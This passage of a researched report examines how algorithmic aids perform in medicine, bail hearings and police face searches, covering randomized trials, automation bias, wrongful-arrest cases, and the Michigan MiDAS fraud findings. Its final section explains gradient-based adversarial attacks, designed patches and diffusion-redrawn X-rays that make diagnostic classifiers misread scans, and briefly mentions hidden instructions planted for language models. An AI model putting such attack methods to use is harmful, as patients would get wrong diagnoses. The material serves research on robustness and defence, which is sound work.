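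The scores also don't measure how safe the system would be in a clinic. The journal publishes cases because they are unusual and instructive, and none of its 304 patients turned out to be healthy. The scores would not penalize a system that suspected a rare disease in every patient with a headache, but in an ordinary practice such a system would send many healthy people for needless tests. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, and on those the gap between the system and the physicians is 33 percentage points rather than 47.

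The score also treats all of MAI-DxO's wrong answers, about 52 in the complex cases, as equally bad. The researchers counted the cost of tests in dollars, but a biopsy has risks that its price doesn't reflect.

The patients were simulated too. Another language model answered questions from the case file and made up a plausible result for any test the file didn't include. Real patients forget when the pain began, or leave out how much they drink. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King of Microsoft AI criticises older multiple-choice tests of medical AI on similar grounds: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." MAI-DxO's test is much better in this respect, but it still uses published cases, which somebody has already solved and written up.

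Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The study would address the problems of artificial patients and an unusual mix of cases, but it would not show what happens to patients when doctors act on the system's advice.

### Bail hearings in Wisconsin

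One randomized trial in the criminal courts resembles MASAI. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from their trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge either releases the accused on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. In randomly chosen hearings, the judge received the PSA's three risk scores and a recommendation calculated from them by a fixed formula. In the other hearings the judge received neither, but the researchers knew what the formula would have recommended.

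| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Same decision as the PSA recommended | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one hearing in 18. It hardly changed how often the judge demanded bail.

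To test whether the decisions improved, the researchers counted a signature bond as wrong if the person then failed to appear (or, in separate analyses, committed a new crime or a new violent crime). They counted cash bail as wrong if the person would not have done so on a signature bond. As in the New York study, nobody can observe what a person would have done under a decision the judge did not make, but random assignment offers a way around this problem.

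In an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group, the judge without the score gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 appear in court and 150 do not. With the score, the judge again gives 750, of whom 610 appear and 140 do not. N is the number in each group who would appear if everyone had a signature bond. It is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same for both groups. The judge wrongly demands bail from N − 600 people without the score and from N − 610 with it. The score therefore prevents ten wrongful demands for bail, whatever N is, and ten releases that end in a missed court date.

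In the real trial, the share of wrong decisions was the same with the PSA as without it. No group of defendants had their cases decided by the PSA alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it might have had. The PSA alone would have been wrong significantly more often than the judge about failures to appear and new violent crime, and would have required bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also made the decisions worse.

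These comparisons treat an unnecessary demand for bail and a missed court date as equally bad. Someone who considers a missed court date much worse might find the PSA's severity acceptable. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found the recommendations unnecessarily harsh unless a county gives enough weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes. It also found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men it scored as risky, with no substantial effect on racial differences.

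The trial had fewer than 1,000 hearings in each group, so it could easily have missed an improvement of a percentage point or two. It also tested a simple tool in one county, so it does not refute the New York simulations, in which a purpose-built model replaced the judges. But courts that use the PSA are using the simple tool, not the simulated model, and judges who are allowed to ignore it often do. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider literature and similarly concluded that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how judges respond to them.

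### Readers who receive wrong advice

The judge in Dane County overruled the software in about a quarter of the hearings where its recommendation was available. Officials and vendors often present the freedom to overrule software as a safeguard, arguing that a person who reviews the output can catch its errors. A trial in ordinary conditions is a poor test of this claim if the software is seldom wrong, so experimenters supply wrong advice on purpose and count how many people follow it.

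In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that the radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time after correct advice, but that after wrong advice the inexperienced did so 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

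If a program misses 12 cancers, a radiologist with a sensitivity of 80% who judges the cases independently of the program would catch nine or ten of them. A radiologist who resists wrong advice only as often as the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study would catch five or six, and one who resists it as often as the least experienced would catch two or three.

That comparison is only an illustration, because choosing the wrong BI-RADS grade is often less serious than missing a cancer. Every mammogram in the experiment came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how well the same radiologists would have graded the 12 without one. The radiologists also knew that their answers would not affect any patient.

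Later work has found the same tendency elsewhere, though not always as strongly. In chest radiography, clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but misled them on hard cases.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports participants' accuracy before they saw the AI's advice, a baseline that Dratsch's experiment lacked. Participants interpreted X-ray examinations, then saw the AI's yes-or-no decision and a heatmap of the areas behind it, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a drop of 9.6 points among students. The harm may have been smaller than in Dratsch's experiment partly because participants had to form their own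 opinion first.

These figures also explain how AI can mislead its users in some cases and still help them on average, as it apparently did in MASAI. If a is the share of cases the AI gets right, participants gain on balance when 13.4 × a is greater than 4.8 × (1 − a), or when a is above about 26%. For students, who gained 13.0 points from correct advice, the break-even share is about 42%. Almost any product on sale would be right more often than that. But when the AI misreads a patient's scan, the reviewer's judgment is worse than it would have been without the software.

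It is hard to say how much of this is automation bias. A 2026 simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as biased, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone, so it can overstate the AI's influence. Asking people why they changed their minds helps a little. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed a grade sometimes did so because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted it more than themselves. When they only became more confident, the main reason was trust in the AI, which does not work as a check if it raises confidence without prompting another look at the image.

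### Comparing faces after the software has

When British police search the custody database, a trained operator compares the faces by eye. The evidence on how well this works comes from laboratory studies, mostly of volunteers who are not police officers.

In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from the kind of software that checks passport applications. Participants made mistakes on about half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work did no better than students, but specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The task is difficult because every candidate resembles the person in the picture.

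Telling people what the software decided also affects their own judgements. Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann showed in 2018 that people compare faces less accurately when the screen shows a wrong label ("same" or "different"). John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin repeated the experiment in 2020 with 376 volunteers, who rated how similar two faces were. The volunteers needed less resemblance to count a pair as a match when it was labelled as one, but the labels did not make them any worse at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones. The effect was the same whether they believed that a computer or a person had made the earlier decision.

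In 2023, Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock reported five experiments in which people compared pairs of faces with the help of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. People did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system would have done alone, because they overruled many of its correct decisions. Carragher and Hancock arranged for the system to err only on easy pairs, which unaided volunteers got right more than 89% of the time, but participants still often failed to correct its errors.

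Unlike these volunteers, detectives can check alibis and phone records and take their time, but some police have gone ahead with an arrest despite evidence against the match.

### Why the trials had no attackers

None of these trials included anyone trying to make the software fail. MASAI and the Dane County trial were designed to estimate a tool's effect on ordinary cases, and included the women and defendants who happened to come. Random sampling suits that purpose but reveals very little about rare, deliberate acts. If someone had tampered with one mammogram in 10,000, about five women in MASAI's AI-supported group would have been affected, too few to show up in any of its results.

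Researchers could include attacks in these trials, but somebody would have to hide a real woman's tumour from the software while her treatment depended on the reading, or give a judge a falsified criminal record for a real defendant. An ethics committee might allow the hidden tumour if another radiologist read the unaltered image in time, but the researchers would have to keep the radiologist being tested from knowing about the second reading. The trial would also cover only the attacks the researchers chose, and good results against those would not guarantee good results against an attacker who had read the paper and tried something else. Using stored images outside the clinic is simpler, and researchers have done this when asking radiologists to spot tampered scans.

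The experiments on wrong advice come closest to an attack, since the experimenters decided when the advice would be wrong. But they changed only the advice, not the image. An attacker who changed the image might deceive the radiologist too. In an arrangement like MASAI's, lowering the software's score from 10 to 9 would be enough to remove the second radiologist, and might also leave the first with a mammogram on which the software had marked nothing.

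## Case reports of wrongful arrests and false accusations

A case report describes how one mistake, starting with a photograph, led to someone being jailed. It can show which checks failed and why, but not how often such failures occur.

Most of the detail about wrongful arrests after a face search comes from lawsuits. The claims in a complaint are allegations until the other side admits them or a court decides. In the four cases below, nobody seriously disputes that a face search led police to the person they arrested, or that the case then collapsed. The disputes are about what the officers knew and who is to blame.

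### Stolen watches in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, and a baseball cap shaded his face. Five months later a detective requested a face search using a dim, low-resolution still from the footage, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in Robert Williams's lawsuit against the city. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents Williams and campaigns against police use of face recognition. James Craig, the police chief at the time, publicly conceded the picture was blurry.

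The Michigan State Police ran the search and sent back Williams's name with a photograph from an expired driving licence. The state also had a newer licence photograph, which did not come up as a likely match. That should have raised doubts, since if Williams had been the thief, the search would probably have matched both photographs. The report had a warning in capitals that the result was only a lead and not probable cause, the legal ground American police need for an arrest. It included no similarity score or other candidates.

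Another detective, Donald Bussa, then put Williams's current licence photograph in a line-up of six photos. A shop assistant had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its staff appear in court, so Bussa showed the line-up to a security consultant who had only watched the video. According to the ACLU, the consultant already knew that a face search had produced a match, compared the six photos with a still from the same footage, and picked Williams.

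Bussa wrote the warrant request that day. It mentioned a facial recognition "hit" and the consultant's choice, but not that the consultant had never seen the thief in person. It also left out a number plate that police had linked to the thief through other thefts and that had no connection with Williams. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping approved the request, as did a prosecutor and a magistrate.

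Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and no detective had checked where he was. Craig called it "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The city paid Williams $300,000 in a 2024 settlement, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*.

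### A regular customer in Florida

Robert Dillon's case, in which police reported a "93% match", was similar. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Dillon in July, alleges that the search used an officer's phone photographs of a computer screen playing the restaurant's footage, and that the suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. A sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and emailed the 93% figure to the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell. The email allegedly did not mention how many candidates the software had returned or how the others had scored.

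O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced. The complaint alleges that the warrant application left out this call, the fruitless search of number plate records, and the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular customer. The application did include the fact that the man picked from the line-up was the man the software had identified, as if two separate sources agreed.

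The witness was the restaurant's manager, who wrote of being completely sure. But the manager had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. Nobody showed the girl any photographs. Dillon spent a night in jail and had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out.

According to Biometric Update, the police say that two witnesses picked Dillon, but the complaint describes only one. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, said face search results "are never 'matches'" and that any officer who treated one as probable cause was solely liable. Dillon's amended complaint no longer names that office as a defendant. The sheriff of Jacksonville, whose sergeant had reported the "match", said that if anyone offered a face search hit as probable cause, he would probably kick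 them out of his office. The Jacksonville Beach police, who obtained the warrant, said they could not comment.

### The photograph on a forged card

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake military identity card withdrew thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar case, and their software returned a potential suspect who resembled Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts, and she then became a suspect.

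West Fargo police had searched with the photograph on the fake card, so the software never compared Lipps with the woman in the video. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted this in March 2026 and said that his detectives had wrongly assumed the search included the surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The charging documents, as described in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, presented Lipps as the person the software had identified in the video.

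A correct match to that photograph would have identified the person pictured on the card, who may not have been the person carrying it. If the thief had used a stolen picture of Lipps, matching it to Lipps would have been correct, and an accuracy test would have counted the search as a success.

Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she was in custody for 163 days, until 24 December. Not all of that time resulted from the face search. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps first spent several months in a Tennessee jail while the state dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. North Dakota then set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay. In her lawsuit, she says that she differed from the woman in the video in build, facial features and tattoos, and that bank records placed her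 in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Her lawyer told Fargo police about the alibi on 12 December, and the charges were dropped 11 days later, by which time she had lost her home and her car.

The police account changed. In Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), published a week before the admission, the chief described the department's checks and balances and complained that reporters had left out context. He also said that Fargo police did not know Lipps was in the local jail until 5 December. Kramer's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* reports that six Fargo detectives received an email about her arrest in July. Both can be true, because she did not reach the local jail until 30 October, but detectives who knew of the arrest could have asked where she was.

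West Fargo's police had the same lead but charged nobody because they did not have enough evidence. When Fargo's police finally searched with the surveillance pictures, other people came to their attention, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the dismissal of the charges against Lipps allows prosecutors to charge her again, and that her lawyer says the police have never formally cleared her. The city denies all her allegations and wants the judge to dismiss her $10 million claim, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

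### A burglary in Milton Keynes

The British case is the least documented of the four. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Gould, gives the fullest account. Thames Valley Police were looking for a burglar in Milton Keynes, and a face search matched a CCTV still to a custody picture of Choudhury more than four years old. Choudhury lived 100 miles away in Southampton and had no convictions. Hampshire police arrested him at Thames Valley's request. He spent almost 10 hours in custody, until the officers who came to interview him saw him and quickly agreed that he was not the man in the CCTV still. They might have reached the same conclusion from a recent photograph, without an arrest.

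Choudhury's picture was in the database only because police had arrested him before, which Gould says was also wrongful. If so, the first mistake exposed him to the second, because every later search could return his face. Gould thinks the officers who reviewed the match noticed little more than that both men looked Asian. Choudhury is now suing.

### Checks that repeat the search

Nominally, several people checked each result before an arrest. In Williams's case, they were a detective, a witness, a sergeant, a prosecutor and a magistrate. If each had looked at different evidence, they would have been very unlikely to all miss the same mistake.

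The investigator, witness, prosecutor and judge in these cases all relied on the same evidence, a resemblance between the suspect and the culprit. A face search selects for resemblance, so the two faces look alike when an investigator compares them, and a witness may pick an innocent lookalike almost as readily as the culprit. Line-ups add to the problem because police choose the other photographs to resemble the suspect rather than the culprit. The prosecutor and judge generally don't compare the faces. They read an application that reports a match and an identification, both of which follow from that resemblance.

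Detroit's former police chief once estimated that the facial recognition software, used alone, would misidentify people 96% of the time. His estimate was a public remark rather than a measurement, but it can serve as an illustration. At that rate, 40 of 1,000 leads would be right and 960 wrong. Suppose a witness viewing a line-up picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. The witness would then pick 32 guilty people and 576 innocent ones. A suspect chosen by both the software and the witness would be about 5% likely to be guilty, hardly more than the 4% before the line-up. If witnesses picked innocent suspects only 10% of the time, the likelihood of guilt would be 25%, still far too low for an arrest.

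The prosecutor and the judge could rule out the 576 only if the application included information that distinguished those people from the guilty, such as a home 300 miles away. This is why the omissions alleged in the Williams and Dillon cases matter so much. Unintentional omissions would have had the same effect.

The source of a lead can also get lost as people pass it on. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the culprit to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software. Police in two other counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" the culprit as a suspect in the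 first county's case. The three cases seemed to support each other, but they all relied on one search by an unknown person.

Police often had, or could have obtained, evidence unrelated to appearance to check a facial recognition match. Officers in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for the DNA and fingerprint results, which would have pointed to someone else. Some police overlooked obvious physical differences. Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in New York, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in 2023.

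Police chiefs usually blame the officers. Detroit's new chief blamed investigative lapses for a false arrest that came to light in 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023). The officers in these cases do seem to have ignored instructions to treat a result only as a lead. But the argument that face search is safe because police treat results as leads assumes that officers follow such instructions, and in Detroit they did not follow a warning printed in capitals on the report itself.

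### What the number of known cases can tell

The ACLU keeps the best-known count of Americans whom police have wrongly arrested after a false face match. The count stood at 15 in June 2026 (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). The ACLU is not neutral, but it publishes names, places and dates that anyone can check. In more than half of the cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up.

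The count is almost certainly too low. In November, a federal judge allowed a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio to proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police in Kentucky had arrested Osorio in 2024 over a bad cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. Kentucky is not among the states the ACLU listed in June. Cases can also take years to become public. Dillon's amended complaint gives the dates of the arrest and the first public report for 12 other people, and the gap between the two ranges from about two months to nearly five years, with a median of nine or ten months.

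This count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many face searches American police run or how many arrests follow. The known cases are compatible with very different rates. If police had made 100,000 such arrests and all the wrongful ones were known, the rate would be 15 in 100,000, or 0.015%. If they had made 10,000 and only one wrongful arrest in ten had become known, the rate would be 150 in 10,000, or 1.5%, which is a hundred times higher.

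These cases are also an unusual sample. Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, which made the mistake much easier to prove. An innocent person who lives near the crime scene and was home alone that evening has no such alibi and may plead guilty to get out of jail. A defendant may also never learn that a face search started the investigation. Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, which is consistent with the higher false match rates for Black people in some audits, but the list is too small and selective for measuring how much of the disparity is due to the software.

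### Forty thousand false findings of fraud

There is a much better count of false accusations for MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment system that made fraud findings by itself, because the agency had a record of every finding and eventually reviewed them. An early review of 22,427 findings made by the software alone overturned 93% of them, which is the figure usually quoted. The full review covered October 2013 to August 2015.

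| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

In all, the agency had made about 44,000 findings of fraud that it could not defend. Michigan charged a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest. Many claimants missed the questionnaire because it went to an online account they no longer used, and some first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund. By 2017 the state had repaid about $21 million. In 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action by people whose money it had seized.

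These percentages are shares of accusations, not of all claims, so they do not give the system's average error rate. If MiDAS had examined a million honest claims and wrongly accused 44,000 of the claimants, its specificity would have been 95.6%, which might have seemed acceptable. An overturned finding also does not prove that the claimant was honest, because the agency may only have lacked evidence of intent.

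Findings with some staff involvement were correct much more often, but this comparison is not a fair test of human review because the agency did not assign cases at random. The cases that reached staff may have differed from the rest. Even so, 44% is a very poor result for decisions that a person had supposedly looked at.

A bad rule in MiDAS applied to every claimant who met its conditions, whereas a careless detective harms one suspect at a time. But because the rule applied uniformly and the decisions were recorded, the harm was easier to find and undo once the state accepted there was a problem. American police have no equivalent list of everyone they have arrested after a face search.

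### Why medicine has so few case reports

Medicine has no well-known list of patients harmed by diagnostic software. This is weak evidence that such patients are rare, because diagnostic errors are much harder to notice than wrongful arrests. Dillon knew at once that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, but a woman whose breast cancer is missed goes home relieved and may not learn of the error for a year or more. A woman whom the software wrongly flags has more tests, learns that she is healthy, and has little reason to ask why she was recalled.

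Even when a missed cancer is discovered, it is difficult to trace to the software. The tumour may not have been visible at the time. A radiologist usually read the same scan, and the hospital may not have kept the software's output or recorded which version it was using. Even in MASAI, nobody can tell which of the interval cancers in the AI-supported group a second radiologist would have found. Arrests are better documented, because police have to set out their grounds in a warrant application and a lawsuit can force them to hand over their emails.

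The main public source on failures of medical devices in the United States is MAUDE, a database of reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives from manufacturers, hospitals and patients. In 2023, David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. About 16% described harm to a patient, and another 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm. Problems with the device's input data contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in how people used the device accounted for 7%, but were about four times as likely to cause harm.

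Later work suggests that the MAUDE database lacks much of the important information about AI devices. In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about these devices. They judged that 108 might have involved the AI, and that another 148 contained too little information to tell. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues could link only 943 reports to 823 AI devices, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them. Products with few or no reports are not necessarily safe. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but software with a sensitivity of 95% is working as designed when it misses one cancer in 20, so a hospital may see nothing to report. Like the ACLU's list, MAUDE can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the FDA does not know how many scans each product has read.

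Many breast screening services already review the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers. If they also kept the software's score and version number for every examination, reviewers could separate the cancers the software scored as low-risk from those it flagged but a radiologist dismissed. They would still have to guess what the radiologist would have done without the score.

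## Laboratory attacks on diagnostic and face-recognition models

The face searches in those cases returned innocent people by accident, whereas laboratory researchers cause such errors on purpose. They use stored images or volunteers, so no patient or suspect is at risk. They measure how often a model fails and how much they had to change its input.

Some attacks change an image too slightly to affect how a doctor would read it. Others change what the image shows, for instance by painting out a tumour, and others hide instructions for a language model in the material it reads. A more robust model, or a doctor who looks at the scan, can help against slight changes. Neither helps much once the tumour has been painted out, so the hospital has to protect the image on its way from the scanner. Hidden instructions would be harmless if the model could reliably distinguish its user's instructions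 from everything else it reads.

### How a gradient attack works

A model that reads chest X-rays is a very long formula that computes a score from the brightness of all the pixels. During training, developers use a number called the loss to measure how wrong the model's answers are, and adjust the model's parameters to lower it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Developers and attackers both use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if a particular parameter or pixel's brightness increased slightly.

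The simplest attack takes a single step. If x is the image, y the correct answer, θ the parameters and L the loss, the altered image is:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry for each pixel. The sign function keeps only each entry's sign, so the attack brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction makes the answer worse. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and keep the total change to any pixel within a limit.

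Such small changes can work because there are so many pixels. Suppose a grey image has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a model multiplies each pixel by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and outputs "cancer" if the total is above a threshold. One patient's total is 0.4 above it. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 0.01 × 0.001 × 50,176, or about 0.5, and the output changes to "no cancer". If noise shifts each pixel by 0.01 up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total typically moves by 0.01 × 0.001 × √50,176, or about 0.002. To move the total by 0.4, noise would typically have to shift each pixel by about 1.8, more than the whole range from black to white.

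In this example the attacker's change is 224 times as effective as noise of the same size, and 224 is the square root of the number of pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that a similar rule holds for real models, which are not simple sums, provided the boundary between one answer and another is not too sharply curved. If an image has d pixels, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as large as the smallest harmful change before it alters the answer. The rule matched the paper's measurements on several image classifiers. The paper also shows that an attacker limited to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as large as the smallest harmful one, which may still be too faint to see.

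Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, so the formula describes a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can instead train a similar model, alter an image to mislead it, and hope the same image also misleads the target.

### Faint changes to scans

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on the best published systems of the time. The classifiers looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

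| Images given to the model | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Designed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch taken from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under every designed attack, the classifiers performed worse than chance. Under the white-box attack with faint changes, their average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%, so a hospital could not have protected itself by ignoring low-confidence results.

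The black-box attacker in this experiment knew the target model's architecture, meaning its arrangement of layers and connections. Finlayson and colleagues prepared the altered images on a separately trained model with the same architecture. An outsider who had to guess the architecture would probably do worse, but the researchers point out that most medical image models adapt one of a few published architectures, so guessing may not be hard.

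The patches were small, plainly visible pictures that covered part of the scan. An attacker can prepare one patch in advance and use it on any image, even by sticking it to the camera lens. The researchers also tested patches cut from ordinary images that the model had most confidently assigned to the wrong class. These were far less effective, so the designed patches did not work merely by hiding part of the picture.

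Eight years later, unprotected models are still about as easy to mislead. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) reports attacks on nine classifiers of children's chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, using only images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Multi-step white-box attacks that changed pixels by at most 1% reversed 93% to 100% of the answers, and one-step attacks reversed 71%. The researchers had adapted the classifiers from general-purpose image models and added no protection, so the results do not measure the robustness of any product that hospitals use.

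Attackers who can only submit images and see the results seem to do less harm, at least with few attempts. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, ran two such attacks on four recent chest X-ray models, and the largest drop in the area under the curve was 0.12. That attack used 80 queries per image, which is few for this method, so an attacker who used more might do more harm.

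Attacks can also make changes that are at least as large as pixel noise but harder to see. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) redrew each X-ray with an image generator, using the target model's gradients to steer it towards versions that the model would misread. For three classifiers that looked for partly collapsed lungs, the area under the curve fell from 0.79 to 0.39, from 0.76 to 0.56 and from 0.68 to 0.40. A model that scores below 0.5 will, more often than not, rank a healthy patient as more likely to have the condition than a patient who has it. A clinician compared the redrawn images with the originals and judged that the diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of them.

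In a second experiment, the classifiers looked for 15 chest conditions at once, and the clinician's diagnosis stayed the same for only 73.8% of the images. In the rest, the generator had apparently changed the medical content, so the classifier's new answer may not have been a mistake. A clinician's initial check is the only basis for separating the two groups, and Pal and colleagues want several radiologists to repeat it.

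They also report that their attack did more damage than standard gradient attacks, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. Against one classifier for collapsed lungs, the standard multi-step attack lowered the area under the curve only from 0.756 to 0.745, a smaller drop than the one-step attack caused. More steps should do at least as much damage as one, so the researchers probably ran the multi-step attack with poor settings.

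In all these experiments, a doctor who looked at the altered scan would usually still see the disease, so having a doctor check every scan gives a hospital some protection. That protection is lost when software discharges patients on its own, as DERM can.

### Whether compression is as dangerous as an attack

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, trained a chest X-ray model on 600 images and tested it on 150. A one-step attack that changed pixels by at most 2.1% cut its accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. With so few test images, the second figure could be anywhere between about 54% and 70%, but the drop is too large to be chance. Gabriel and Yusuf argue that JPEG compression, differences between scanners and transmission faults change images by similar amounts, and so may already be causing similar failures in ordinary use.

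They did not test compression or random noise. Their argument is based on the size of a change, not its direction. Their images measured 224 by 224 pixels, so by the square-root rule, a change in a random direction would have to be more than 200 times as large as the smallest harmful change to cause harm.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska added random noise with a typical size of 3%, three times the largest change their main attacks made to any pixel. The noise barely affected the models' answers on unaltered images, but it usually restored the original answer on attacked images, apparently because it disrupted the attacker's pattern. They used this effect to detect attacks.

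Direct tests of compression, which differs from random noise, are also reassuring. *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate* (Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial program on the X-rays of 335 patients whose lung nodules surgeons later removed. The program found 188 of the nodules in the original images, 184 in files compressed to a tenth of their size, and 175 in files compressed to a fiftieth. Only the drop to 175 was statistically significant. If compression had reduced the program's performance in the same proportion as the attack reduced that of Gabriel and Yusuf's model, the program would have found about 130.

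Mammogram classification tolerated far more compression. In *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification*, Jo, Choi and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on uncompressed images and tested it on compressed ones. The area under the curve stayed at 0.87 at a compression ratio of 1,000 and fell to 0.73 only at a ratio of 10,000. Radiological societies in Britain, Germany and Canada recommend ratios of 15 to 25 for mammograms.

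However, these tests changed images less than the attack did. Going by Jo and colleagues' figures for one example, compressing a mammogram a thousandfold changed its pixels by a typical 0.06% of the available range, much less than 2.1%. So compression seems safe partly because it changes images less than Gabriel and Yusuf assume, and partly because it is not aimed at the model's weaknesses.

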